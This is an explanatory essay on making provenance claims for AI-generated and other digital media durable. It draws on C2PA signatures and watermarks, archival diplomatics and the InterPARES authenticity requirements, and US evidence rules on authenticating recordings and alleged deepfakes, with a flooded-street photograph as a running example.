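# What archival science and forensic authentication teach about durable provenance for AI content

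## What is a provenance claim, and in what ways can it fail?

A provenance claim is a statement about who or what made a photograph, recording or text, when and how it was made, and how it has changed since. Newspapers have long made such claims in captions and credit lines. Now that generative AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce, camera makers, software companies and AI developers attach the claims to files in a form that a computer can check. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists laws passed in the European Union, China, South Korea and California that call for some kind of marking on AI-made media. However, the marks often go missing, and some are false.

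Suppose a river floods a town. A resident photographs the street with a phone, which records the time, the place and its model in the file. The resident sends the picture to the local newspaper, where an editor crops out a neighbour's face before publishing it. A reader uploads the newspaper's version to a social platform, which shrinks it, compresses it again and removes the attached data. A stranger then takes a screenshot of the post, uses an AI tool to raise the water from the doorsteps to the windowsills, and reposts the result.

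Someone who comes across that last version can ask where it came from, whether anyone has changed it, and whether the street really looked like that. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. The picture came from the resident's phone by way of a newspaper, a platform, a screenshot and an AI tool. It changed at every step after the phone, though only the AI tool changed what it shows, and the water in it is now the wrong depth.

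Suppose the resident's own file turns up two years later under a caption about a different town. Its origin is sound and its content is unaltered, but the caption leads readers to believe something false. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that technical checks can create a false sense of trust in legitimate content that someone has taken out of context. A doctored picture can also turn out to show something true, as the stranger's would have if the river had reached the windowsills an hour after the post.

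People use "authenticity" to mean different things. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, applies it to media whose origin, integrity and history people can verify and which nobody has deceptively manipulated. Young and colleagues use it for media that a camera or microphone captured from real life. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, uses it for content that truthfully represents real events. The NSA's sense is the most useful because it leaves truth out. An item is authentic if it is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. The authenticity of a press release therefore depends on whether it is genuine or forged, not on whether its statements are accurate.

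### Plain metadata, hashes and signatures

The phone's note of time and place is metadata, meaning data that describes the picture without being part of it. Cameras write much of it in Exif (Exchangeable Image File Format). The news trade adds fields under a standard from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a body of news agencies, publishers and software makers. According to the IPTC user guide, someone fills in fields such as Creator, Date Created or Location Created in ordinary photo software and presses Save, and the software writes the values into the file's headers, separate from the pixels. Changing a value later takes the same steps as entering it.

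Nothing in the format checks a field against the picture. One of the guide's sample entries, for a newspaper photograph of a farmer planting onions, gives the source as "original digital capture of a real life scene", but its Instructions field describes a scan from a colour negative. This inconsistency does no harm in a teaching sample, but a false date can be entered just as easily. NIST concludes that metadata on its own is "neither tamper-evident nor reliably attributable".

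A hash makes tampering detectable. A hash function takes data of almost any length and computes a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find data that produces a given digest, or two different inputs that produce the same one. Any change to the data will almost certainly change the digest. So if the resident writes down the digest of the flood photograph and a friend later computes the digest of a copy, a match means the copy is exact to the last bit.

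That works only if the stranger can't change the digest. If the digest is stored in the same file as the photograph, the stranger who raises the water in the picture can compute a new digest and overwrite the old one.

A digital signature deals with this by using two mathematically related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the procedure. In most of the approved schemes, the signer uses a hash function *H* to compute a digest *H(m)* of the data *m*, and combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature *s*. A recipient, whose copy *m′* may have been altered, then computes *H(m′)* and runs a verification procedure on *H(m′)*, *s* and the public key. The check succeeds only if *m′* is the same as *m* and the matching private key produced *s*. The stranger can still compute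 a new digest for the altered picture, but cannot sign it without the private key.

A valid signature does not show who owns the key. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, and the signature will still be valid. A certificate is meant to solve this problem. It is a small file that names the owner of a public key and is signed by a certification authority, an organisation whose job is to confirm that the key belongs to the person or company named. The recipient then doesn't need to know the signer but must trust the authority, and usually relies on a list of authorities that someone else has drawn up. NIST points out that authorities differ in the proof of identity they require, and that attackers occasionally compromise one.

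Suppose the resident's phone had signed the photograph together with the time and place, under a certificate from a trusted authority. A checker could establish that this key signed this exact picture and these exact details. The details may still be wrong, for instance if the phone's clock was wrong. NIST compares the signature to a notary's stamp, and mentions a camera that signs an image after AI inside the camera has modified it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group behind the leading standard for signed provenance data, says a successful check shows that the data are well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone associated with a known trust list, but not whether they are true.

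### Where a claim can live

In C2PA, a manifest is the signed package of provenance statements attached to a file. Its public name is Content Credential. A photograph's manifest is normally stored in the same file as the pixels but in a separate section, so copying only the pixels omits it.

A watermark is part of the content itself. Software changes the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder later reads a short message from those changes, often just a reference number. Visible logos are watermarks too, but almost anyone can remove or add one.

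A fingerprint is also a hash, but one that gives similar codes for similar pictures. It is stored in an outside database rather than in the file. Somebody has to compute and store the code in advance so that a later holder of the picture can compute it again and look for a match. The database may link to a manifest store, a collection of manifests that people can search when a file has lost its own.

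Raw text fits this scheme badly. A PDF can carry metadata, but when someone pastes a paragraph from one program into another, the metadata isn't copied with it.

### Five tests

A provenance claim can fail in several ways, wherever it is stored. It helps to distinguish these failures because they come from different people with different motives.

- Ordinary copying: people and platforms forward, shrink, recompress and screenshot files without meaning any harm. A claim passes if someone who holds the copy can still get at it. Platforms often discard metadata for a decent reason, such as keeping the location of the resident's home out of a public post.
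- Legitimate editing: an editor crops or brightens a picture. A claim passes if it stays with the edited version and records what the editor did. C2PA (2025) concedes that someone may modify an item without updating its provenance data.
- Deliberate stripping: someone wants the history gone. Unlike a platform that recompresses everything in the same way, this person can choose the tool, inspect the result and try again. A claim passes if nobody can remove it without spoiling the picture, or if others can recover it from somewhere else.
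- Forgery: someone attaches a false claim, alters a true one, or moves a true one onto a different item. The method passes if a checker can tell. Golaszewski and colleagues report that Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI image.
- The passage of time: nobody touches the file, but certificates expire, formats fall out of use and databases close. A claim passes if a stranger can still check it years later.

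A provenance claim can stop validating within a year or so, even if the file has not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues show this with an image from a pilot programme of the Arizona Secretary of State, which validated in January 2025 and failed a year later. US law requires officials to keep certain election records for longer than that, at 22 months. Over a longer period, quantum computers could undermine the signature schemes now in use. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, the US government in August 2024 approved two standards designed to resist them.

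Forgery should be understood broadly, because people can deceive with true statements. Young and colleagues describe a case that also applies to the flood example. Suppose an official who wants to deny the flood takes the resident's genuine photograph, uses an AI tool to erase one floating branch, and posts the result. The tool adds a signed, accurate statement that AI modified part of the image. If a platform shortens this to "AI-generated", viewers may suspect that the real flood was faked. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, a term that also covers making synthetic content look authentic. The attack works without breaking any cryptography, because the platform's label omits details that are in the signed statement. Young and colleagues therefore suggest that verification sites show where in the picture the edit occurred and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. They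 ask social platforms to let users download the full manifest or explore it with other tools.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, partly because passing one can make it harder to pass another. A signature's hash changes when a single pixel changes, so it catches the raised water. But it also changes when the newspaper crops the picture or the platform compresses it, and the new hash doesn't show which of these happened. A fingerprint allows a looser comparison, so the compressed copy matches again, but so might a copy in which someone has altered a small but important detail, such as a street sign. Young and colleagues warn that a minor modification can change the meaning without changing the fingerprint. Better engineering can narrow this gap but seems unlikely to close it, because software that compares pixels has no access to the editor's intentions.

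Where a provenance claim is stored also affects how it can fail. In Young and colleagues' comparison, signed provenance resists forgery but does not survive platforms that remove it. Watermarks survive those platforms because they are in the pixels, but someone who works out the algorithm can write the same mark into another picture. Using both covers both weaknesses. But even with fingerprints added, the comparison does not credit the combination with resisting a determined attempt at removal, and Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to defeat all three. The comparison does not assess how the methods hold up with age.

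### Why look to archives and courts

The engineers have the least experience with old records, since C2PA dates only from 2021. Archivists look after records that are centuries old, and courts often have to rule on documents whose makers are dead, missing or lying. Neither could count on the maker having used the right equipment. They had to work out what makes a copy as good as an original, which alterations matter, whom to believe about where a record has been, and what to conclude when part of its history is missing. The flood photograph raises all of these problems within a day.

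Content provenance technology has also begun to overlap with archival and forensic work. The NSA and its partners suggest Content Credentials for national archives, legal records and crime scene photographs. They also acknowledge that credentials don't protect against someone removing an item from a collection along with any evidence that it was there.

The comparison is limited because platforms have less time and information. An archive can often find out which office sent it a box of files, and a judge can call a witness and adjourn for a week, but a platform that receives a picture from a stranger must decide within moments how to label it. Archival and courtroom practices may be too slow for a platform, or may depend on people who have no counterpart along the route the flood photograph took.

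## What makes a record authentic in diplomatics and archival science?

Medieval rulers granted land and privileges by charter, so a monastery that had lost its charter, or had never had one, had a strong motive to forge one. The best-known forgery of the age is the Donation of Constantine, in which the fourth-century Roman emperor appears to give the pope authority over the western empire. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that nobody at Constantine's court could have written it, because its Latin was too late and it called Roman officials "satraps". In 1681 Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine monk, published *De re diplomatica*, which set out general rules for telling genuine documents from false ones. Diplomatics, the study of the form, making and transmission of documents, takes its name from the book.

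In *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry*, Heather MacNeil (2004) recounts that Mabillon established what a genuine document from a particular time and place should look like, and reproduced two hundred originals with his reasons for accepting them. An examiner could then compare a doubtful charter with the known practices of the office that had supposedly issued it. The result mattered a good deal because people used old charters to press legal claims.

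### The form of a document

Diplomatists divide a document's form into intrinsic and extrinsic elements. Intrinsic elements are parts of its wording, such as the names of the parties, the date, the business and the signatures of witnesses. A traditional document names the parties at the top, sets out the business in the middle and ends with the signatures. Extrinsic elements are parts of its appearance, such as the layout, ink colour, lettering and seal. MacNeil, in *Providing Grounds for Trust* (2000), notes that these gave the most obvious proof of authenticity, but that examiners could study them only on the original. Diplomatists also check the writing material, and reject a diploma of Childebert I, a sixth-century Frankish king, if it is on parchment instead of papyrus.

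A transcript of a charter keeps the wording but loses the ink, handwriting and seal. A screenshot of a press release likewise loses some features of the electronic document. MacNeil counts deliberately chosen colours, hyperlinks, image resolution, time stamps and watermarks as extrinsic elements of electronic records, along with the digital signature, which MacNeil likens to the medieval seal.

Archivists separate authenticity from reliability. Duranti and MacNeil, in *The Protection of the Integrity of Electronic Records* (1996), call a record reliable when it can stand for the facts it describes. That depends on how complete its form is and how tightly rules controlled its making, such as who could sign it and who else had to report the same fact. Authenticity concerns what happens afterwards, and an authentic record is exactly as reliable as it was when its maker set it aside. If the clock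 in the resident's phone was an hour slow, the flood photograph gives the wrong time, and even perfect custody will preserve that error. An archivist who quietly corrected the time would make the record less authentic, even though it would be more accurate.

### The archival bond

Archival science grew out of diplomatics in the nineteenth century and took groups of records as its subject. To an archivist, a record is a document that someone made or received in the course of an activity and set aside for action or reference. The resident's picture becomes one of the newspaper's records when the editor files it with the story. Filing also creates the archival bond, the link between a record and the other records of the same activity. Duranti and MacNeil consider this bond essential to every record. In a paper folder, the order of the documents shows the bond, with a letter filed between the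 one it answers and its reply. Digital files have no such physical order, so someone has to write the bond down, usually as a classification code or a registration number.

The archival bond helps anyone who doubts a document, because a forger who wants to slip a letter into a well-kept file also has to account for the reply, the register entry and the numbering. The flood photograph had related records on the resident's phone (pictures from a few minutes earlier and later) and in the newspaper's files (the resident's email), but none on the social platform.

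### The InterPARES requirements

In 1996, hearings in a Canadian inquiry into the deployment of soldiers to Somalia dwelt on weak procedures for ensuring that electronic data were authentic (Duranti 2001). In 1999 Luciana Duranti, who had adapted diplomatics to modern office records, became director of InterPARES, an international research project on keeping electronic records authentic over the long term. MacNeil chaired its Authenticity Task Force, whose main product was *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002).

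The document is written for the preserver, the person or institution responsible for keeping records authentic over the long term. Eight benchmark requirements, A.1 to A.8, help the preserver judge records still held by their creator, the person or organisation whose work produced them. Three baseline requirements, B.1 to B.3, govern what the preserver does after taking in the records.

Suppose the flooded town applies to the regional government for relief money. The town engineer drafts a damage report, and the works department emails it in the mayor's name with the resident's photograph attached. Requirement A.1 begins with the attributes that establish the report's identity:

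| Attribute | Meaning | In the town's report |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Whoever has the authority to issue the record, or in whose name it goes out | The mayor |
| Writer | Whoever has the authority to put its content into words | The engineer |
| Originator | The holder of the electronic address it comes from | The works department |
| Addressee | The person or body it is meant for | The regional government |
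| Action or matter | The business it belongs to | The claim for flood relief |
| Dates | When someone wrote, sent, received and filed it | Monday for the text, Tuesday for sending and receipt, Wednesday for filing |
| Archival bond | Its link to other records of the same activity | A file number it shares with the surveys and the government's reply |
| Attachments | Separate documents that form part of the record | The photograph |

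A.1 adds four attributes that bear on integrity: the office that handled the matter, the office that keeps the official record, the types of annotation people have added, and any technical modification, such as a conversion to another format. All of these must stay "inextricably linked" to the record, but InterPARES means a conceptual link and not necessarily a physical one, so they can be kept in a separate profile in a records system. The details must be correct and must move with the record. If the town has since changed its mailing list, for example, the report must stay linked to the version that was in force when the department sent it.

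The other benchmark requirements concern the creator's procedures:

- A.2, access privileges: the creator decides who may create, change, annotate, move or destroy records, gives only those people the means to do so, and monitors them, usually through an audit trail, a log of what each person did to each record.
- A.3, loss and corruption: the creator makes regular back-ups and can rebuild the files from a back-up and the log of later changes.
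- A.4, media and technology: the creator moves records to fresh storage before the old storage decays, and to new formats before the old ones fall out of use.
- A.5, documentary forms: the organisation, not the individual officer, settles what form each kind of record takes.
- A.6, authentication: where the law or the organisation's own needs call for it, rules lay down which records someone must authenticate, who does it and how.
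- A.7, authoritative record: if several copies exist, a procedure identifies the official one.
- A.8, transfer: when records leave the live system, a procedure determines which documentation goes to the preserver with them.

The evidence in this list is about the habits of whoever kept the record, and none of it requires an archivist to look for traces of forgery in the record itself.

The benchmark requirements are cumulative. The more of them a creator has met, and the more fully, the stronger the case for authenticity. This suits archivists, who are judging someone else's past conduct and can't go back and install an audit trail. A town with good back-ups but no rule about official copies has still given them some grounds for trust. MacNeil treats the assessment as a matter of probability, like the assessment of documents in court. However, InterPARES doesn't assign weights to the requirements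 or set a score at which the grounds become sufficient. A later InterPARES study took up a Bayesian belief network, a model for combining uncertain evidence, to help assess how strongly to believe that a system keeps its records authentic.

By contrast, the preserver must meet all of the baseline requirements before vouching for a copy. B.1 requires the preserver to keep unbroken custody of the records, apply and monitor security procedures, and ensure that copying doesn't change the content or any required elements of form. B.2 requires the preserver to document the date of copying, the person responsible, how the copy relates to the records the creator handed over, and how the process affected their form, content, accessibility and use. If the preserver knows that a copy is not fully faithful, users must be able to find that out easily. B.3 requires the archival description, which is the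 catalogue's account of a whole body of records, to include the changes the records have undergone since their creation.

InterPARES doesn't explain why every baseline item is compulsory, but the reason seems clear. The items cover the preserver's own conduct, so the preserver is at fault for any missing evidence. Meeting one requirement well also doesn't make up for failing another. An excellent catalogue, for example, doesn't show what happened to files during a month outside the archive's custody. MacNeil writes that an archive is "not a rehabilitation centre" for records that lost their identity or integrity while with their creator, and that it can at best keep them as authentic as they were on arrival.

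### Integrity without identical bits

According to InterPARES, a record keeps its integrity as long as nothing essential is missing or corrupted. What is essential depends on the message the record has to communicate to serve its purpose, so a record can keep its integrity even if its bits change. An authentic copy of an email can consist of text alone, provided it shows the author, addressee, receivers, date and content. A copy of a map has to keep the colours and other presentation features, but it can be a GIF or a JPEG.

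Duranti and MacNeil had taken a stricter view in 1996. They held that changing any part of a record's physical form, which for them included typefaces and even the software's architecture, produced a different record. They also expected no electronic record to survive in its original form for more than a decade. MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust II* (2002) explains that exact sameness is impossible because software has to turn stored bits into something readable every time anyone opens a file, and the result can differ from what the maker saw. InterPARES concluded that it is possible to preserve only the ability to reproduce an electronic record, not the record itself.

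This standard is far looser than a hash comparison. Under it, the platform's recompressed copy of the flood photograph may well have integrity, since it shows the same street and the same water. The stranger's version doesn't, because the depth of the water is what the picture was meant to show. The newspaper's crop is harder to judge. It keeps the flood intact, but if the neighbour later needs the photograph to prove they were at home that day, the editor has cut out the essential part. An archive can often settle such a question by looking at the business the record served, but people can't do this for most pictures online because they don't know what the pictures were for.

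### Authentication, custody and copies

InterPARES uses "authentication" more narrowly than its ordinary sense of proving that something is genuine. It means a declaration that a record is authentic, made at a specific point in time by someone with the authority to make it. *The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001) adds that authentication "does not establish authenticity over time". A notary's stamp is evidence that a deed was authentic on the day it was stamped, but not that it stayed authentic afterward, and digital signatures have the same limit.

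Archivists have traditionally relied on unbroken custody to keep records authentic over time. MacNeil traces the practice to ancient Rome, where citizens deposited private records in the Tabularium, the state record office, to make them authentic. A modern preserver has to show that it has no reason to alter the records or let others alter them, and that it can prevent or at least minimise loss and change. Even perfect custody isn't enough for electronic records, because a tape can sit in a locked room for twenty years and still yield a false record if the program that reads it drops a column of figures. InterPARES therefore extended the chain of custody to a "chain of preservation", which covers every step of storing, retrieving and displaying a record.

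Since every later version of an electronic record is a copy, archivists need to know when a copy will do. InterPARES recognises three kinds:

- A copy in the form of an original is identical to the original, though someone made it later.
- An imitative copy reproduces both content and form, but a reader can always tell it from the original.
- A simple copy reproduces the content alone, as a typed transcript does.

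People make imitative copies without noticing. Duranti and MacNeil point out that copying a file from the central records system into a personal folder changes some of the data about the record, so the result isn't a copy in the form of an original.

Any of the three is authentic if the official preserver attests to it, and users may then presume it is faithful until someone proves otherwise. For paper records, the preserver's attestation was enough. For electronic records, InterPARES also calls for documentation of how the preserver has kept the records and made the copy. A copy's authority therefore depends more on who is accountable for it than on how closely it resembles the original. An archive's typed transcript of the mayor's report can be an authentic copy, while a stranger's pixel-perfect duplicate lacks an accountable party to attest to it.

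### Presumption and verification

Archives take in too many records to examine individually, so they mostly presume authenticity, inferring it from known facts about how the records were made and kept. The inference starts from organisations' reliance on their own files to do their work, which gives them a reason to keep the files accurate. Courts reason similarly about business records. MacNeil notes that organisations have less reason to keep records accurate once they stop using them. InterPARES holds that electronic files need supporting evidence in any case, because people can alter them without leaving a visible trace. The benchmark requirements specify that evidence.

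If the evidence is thin, the archivist turns to verification, which means examining the records themselves and whatever reliable information exists about them elsewhere. InterPARES lists several methods and leaves the list open:

- comparing the record with copies held elsewhere, or with back-up tapes;
- comparing it with the entries in a register of incoming and outgoing records;
- analysing the text, as Valla did;
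- forensic analysis of the medium, the script and so on;
- studying audit trails;
- hearing the testimony of a trusted third party.

Copies and registers are useful because an examiner can compare the record with them. They are most convincing when someone else controls them and they date from before the dispute. If one person could have altered both the record and the register, their agreement is weak evidence. In the flood example, an examiner could quickly expose the stranger's version by comparing it with the newspaper's copy of the photograph, but only if the examiner knew that the newspaper had one.

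Neither route establishes authenticity with certainty. MacNeil likens the preserver to a judge, who decides what evidence a court may hear, and the users of an archive to the jury that weighs it. A historian may know from other sources that a letter's supposed author was dead when it was written, which can overturn a presumption of authenticity based on impeccable record-keeping.

### What happened when researchers looked at working systems

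Between 1999 and 2001, InterPARES compared its ideas with live electronic systems in the United States, Canada, Italy, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China. *Testing Our Truths* (Gilliland-Swetland, 2002) describes four rounds of case studies in government, universities and companies. The systems included patent and student registration databases, geographic information systems and interactive web applications. Interviewers used a script to question the people who created the records, records managers and technical staff. They sometimes asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answers agreed.

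The researchers then compared the answers with a Template for Analysis, a model of an ideal electronic record drawn from diplomatics. The template listed every known element of form, annotation, context and medium. The task force expected working systems to contain the same elements, even if they looked different.

Surprisingly many of the early systems did not appear to contain records. Their contents kept changing, so they had no fixed form to preserve. MacNeil adds that the researchers sometimes had too little information to tell. Duranti was most concerned about systems whose function required records, such as student information systems and government registers, but that held only fluid data.

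The systems that did hold records captured identity attributes inconsistently. Some displayed an attribute on the face of the record, some kept it in metadata, and others left users to infer it from context. Many did not capture the archival bond at all. This may cause no trouble while the records stay in the system, because the staff know which system they are using and what it is for. It becomes a problem when someone moves the records out and that knowledge doesn't go with them.

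Record creators took more care over the integrity of records than over their identity. They most often protected records by controlling access through passwords and user profiles, followed by rules against changing finished records, by audit trails and by back-ups. They applied these measures to the system as a whole and did little for individual records. Many interviewees seemed confident that this was enough, but MacNeil thinks their confidence "was clearly misplaced" in many cases. Duranti reports that every system containing records met at least two of the eight benchmark requirements, which is a modest result.

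The template didn't do very well either. It suited systems whose contents behaved like traditional documents but was much less help with fluid ones. The researchers had hoped to sort electronic records into types, each with its own authenticity requirements, but they found no general pattern because the elements of form that mattered depended so heavily on the institution and procedure. MacNeil compares the situation to the age of medieval manuscripts, when variation was the norm, and calls the attempt a cautionary tale about "premature universalization". The template also didn't capture context in enough detail, and context turned out to matter most. Several organisations pointed to their audit trails as a significant safeguard, but the researchers couldn't establish what those trails recorded. MacNeil suggests that archivists worry less about whether a record is fixed and more about whether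 the system can track changes to it.

The researchers chose cases for what they might teach, so "many" can't be applied as a rate to other systems. Interviews can show which controls an organisation has, but not how often a false record gets past them. The requirements drew partly on what the creators in the first two rounds were already doing and on rules from an earlier project at the University of British Columbia. When the task force compared the requirements with three records management standards, it found counterparts for most of them. This agreement shows that the requirements reflect professional opinion, but it doesn't show that following them catches forgeries.

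### One origin or several?

Other archivists object to the underlying idea of origin. Since the nineteenth century, archives in the Western tradition have tied each body of records to a single creator, kept it apart from others and left it in the creator's order. Critics reply that records rarely have one source. In 2006 the Canadian archival scholar Tom Nesmith took the example of a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. A catalogue could correctly name Steinbruck, or the North West Company that employed him, as its creator. But writing on birchbark was a practice of Aboriginal communities, and Steinbruck had married an Aboriginal woman. His family kept the journal, and editors and translators later turned it into a coffee-table book. Nesmith considers all of this part of the journal's provenance. The South African archivist Verne Harris, writing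 about the files of the apartheid state, stressed how much officials had destroyed and archivists had left out, and called what remains "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver".

The InterPARES requirements hold up fairly well against part of this criticism. They allow for more than one origin. A.1 has room for an author, a writer, an originator and an addressee, as well as two offices, and B.3 calls for an account of the records' contexts and of later changes. They also address a narrower question than Nesmith does. A historian who wants to use the journal as evidence of relations between traders and Aboriginal communities first has to know that it really dates from 1802, even if interpretation can continue indefinitely after that.

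The reply does not cover people who appear in a record but did not make it, and A.1 has no attribute for them. A colonial office could meet all eight benchmark requirements even if its files misdescribed everyone they mentioned, and an archive could then make authentic copies of those files. This is consistent with a definition of authenticity that leaves out truth, but a reader who sees "authentic" on a catalogue entry may well take it to mean more. The creator also has the first say in which elements of form a record requires, and therefore in what later copies must keep. In the flood example, the list of attributes would include the mayor, the engineer and the works department, but not the neighbour whose face the editor cropped out.

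## What do courts require before they accept a recording as genuine?

An American judge who admits a recording into evidence has found only that a reasonable jury could conclude it is genuine, and the jury may later decide that it isn't. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets this threshold in federal courts. It requires the party offering an item, called the proponent, to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the proponent claims it is. State courts have their own versions of the rule, typically with very similar wording, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI*.

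The threshold for admitting a recording is low. Suppose the resident who photographed the flooded street sues an insurer that denies the water reached the house, and offers the photograph as a picture of the street that morning. Even if the judge suspects that someone doctored it, the jury gets to see it as long as a reasonable juror could find it genuine. On most other questions of admissibility, such as whether an expert's method is reliable, Rule 104(a) requires the judge to be personally persuaded that the answer is probably yes. Lawyers call this stricter standard a preponderance of the evidence. Much of the argument about deepfakes is over which of the two standards should apply to them.

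Whether a court accepts an item also depends heavily on what the proponent claims it is. The newspaper's cropped version would be acceptable as a picture of the street, but not as the untouched file from the resident's phone.

### Meeting the threshold

Rule 901(b) lists examples of evidence that is enough to authenticate an item. The simplest for a photograph is testimony from a witness with knowledge. A neighbour can confirm that the picture shows the street and how high the water was, without having taken it or knowing anything about cameras. The proponent can also point to distinctive characteristics, meaning the item's contents and appearance together with the circumstances. The street sign, the resident's car at the kerb and the email sending the picture to the newspaper within the hour would all count. If nobody saw the event, as when a doorbell camera films an empty street, the proponent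 can describe the process that made the recording and show that it gives accurate results.

In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), the defendant suspected that some wiretap recordings were made by AI and asked to inspect the equipment that had captured them. A federal judge in California refused because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings with evidence of process, by describing how the system worked, and the defendant could take his suspicions to the jury. Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor, included the case among several he collected for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules.

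Courts have sometimes required much more. In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), the image forensics specialist Hany Farid recalls that judges often required negatives or scrutinised timestamps when photographic evidence was new. In *United States v. McMillan* (1974), a federal appeals court applied a technical test for sound recordings that covered the recording device, its operator's competence, any changes to the tape and how the tape had been kept. C2PA manifests are designed to hold much the same information. Iowa's courts declined to adopt the *McMillan* test in 1978. When a defendant argued for it again in a dispute about altered files, the Iowa Court of Appeals (2024) replied that "the foundational bar is low" and that Iowa requires only that a recording be accurate and trustworthy.

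### Certificates, hashes and copies

Rule 902 lists items that can be authenticated without testimony. A public document under a government seal is the traditional example. A 2017 amendment added two kinds of digital evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, such as a phone's log or a security camera's footage. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, a storage medium or a file. In both cases a qualified person signs a certificate instead of appearing in court. The proponent must notify the other side and let it inspect the record and the certificate, so that it can object.

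A certificate under Rule 902(13) contains what a live witness would say about the process and its accuracy. A certificate under Rule 902(14) covers a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hashes. A technician would copy the resident's phone, hash the photograph on the phone and its copy, and certify that the two hashes match.

Neither certificate covers anything before that. If the stranger had saved the doctored picture to the phone a day earlier, the technician's digests would still match. Furman (2026), the committee's chair, points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a certificate under Rule 902(13) likewise leaves the other side free to object that the information is unreliable.

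Courts also don't require a copy's hash to match the original's. The "best evidence" rule requires the original to prove what a photograph or recording contains, but Rule 1003 makes a duplicate equally admissible unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or it would be unfair to admit the copy. A duplicate only has to reproduce the original accurately, so the platform's recompressed copy of the flood photograph would probably qualify even though its hash is different. InterPARES reached a similar view by asking whether a copy had lost anything essential.

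Iowa has accepted a recording of a recording. In *State v. Manning*, a store sent the police the wrong time stamps for its surveillance video, and the detective noticed too late to obtain the correct footage, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The prosecution instead used footage from an officer's body camera, which had captured the store's video. The Iowa Court of Appeals ordered a new trial because it thought no witness had properly authenticated the body-camera footage, but the state's Supreme Court unanimously let the conviction stand. Like a screenshot, such a copy has none of the original's metadata and can't be matched to the original by a hash.

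### Chain of custody

When police seize a phone, the chain of custody starts with a record of who took it, where, when and in what condition, and an identifying number or a seal. Each later entry lists who handed the phone over, who received it, the date and the reason. The record also covers where the phone was kept between transfers and who had access to it. An examiner who copies the phone adds the copying method and the digest of the copy.

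The Federal Rules of Evidence contain no separate rule on chain of custody. Proving it is one way to satisfy Rule 901(a), and how much of that proof a court needs depends on the item. A witness can recognise a carved knife by sight, but bags of white powder look alike, so only an account of the bag's handling can connect the one in court with the one from the defendant's car. Recordings also vary in how much they depend on custody. A neighbour who remembers a flood can vouch for a photograph of it no matter who has held the file. If no witness can confirm what some footage shows, the proponent has to rely much more on how the recording system made it and who has had it since.

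The US Supreme Court noted in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that gaps in the chain of custody normally affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility, and that the prosecution need not call everyone who handled an item. This follows from the low threshold for admission. If a detective left a memory card in a drawer for a weekend without documenting it, a reasonable juror could still believe that nobody touched it. The defence can question the detective about this, and the jury can give the card as little weight as it likes. A judge would exclude the card only if the gap were so bad that no reasonable juror could accept it as the same, unaltered item.

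InterPARES is stricter than the courts, since it requires a preserver to maintain unbroken custody. I think this is because the opposing party in court has every reason to look for a gap in custody and can question the person responsible. An archive vouches for its records to readers who may arrive decades later, when nobody is left to question. A social platform that labels a photograph for strangers is closer to the archive's position than to the court's.

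The custodian's evidence can settle a dispute even without a full chain of custody. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), which Capra also describes, a man suing over a fight with casino security alleged that deepfake software had fabricated his speech in the surveillance footage, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. A police systems administrator declared that the department could not add sound or pictures to its recordings. A forensic analyst for the casino's owner reported that the owner's files were authentic. The judge watched the footage, saw no sign of alteration and rejected the claim. However, because the man had asked for a sanction over altered evidence, he had to prove the alteration by a preponderance of the evidence, a heavier burden than a party opposing evidence normally carries.

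### A video with no digital history

In October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Amyda* on a video of someone sexually abusing a woman while she was asleep (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The woman had received the video, but the police could not recover the device that had made it or establish its digital history. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her own body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as the defendant.

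The defence argued that only someone who had witnessed the abuse or could explain how the recording was made could authenticate the video. It also invoked the best evidence rule, arguing that the video was a copy and that AI can now produce convincing fabrications. The trial judge admitted the video, the jury convicted, and the Iowa Court of Appeals affirmed.

The Supreme Court did the same, holding that circumstantial evidence can authenticate a recording and that the woman's detailed testimony was enough to support a finding that the video showed what the prosecution said it showed. Iowa's counterpart to Rule 1003 lets a court exclude a copy if there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity, but defence counsel had pointed only to well-known examples of deepfakes and had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

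Hardly any of the identity attributes that InterPARES lists were available here. The video had no established creation date, no file of related records and no account of how it had been passed on. Software for checking Content Credentials would have had nothing to check. The prosecution did not need these because its claim concerned what the video showed, and a witness knew the room and the people independently of the file. So provenance can be established without technical labels, but this depends on finding someone who knows the scene and will testify about it. Someone who comes across the flood photograph online usually has no such witness. Even in *Amyda*, the testimony left much of the file's history unknown, including whether anyone had trimmed it.

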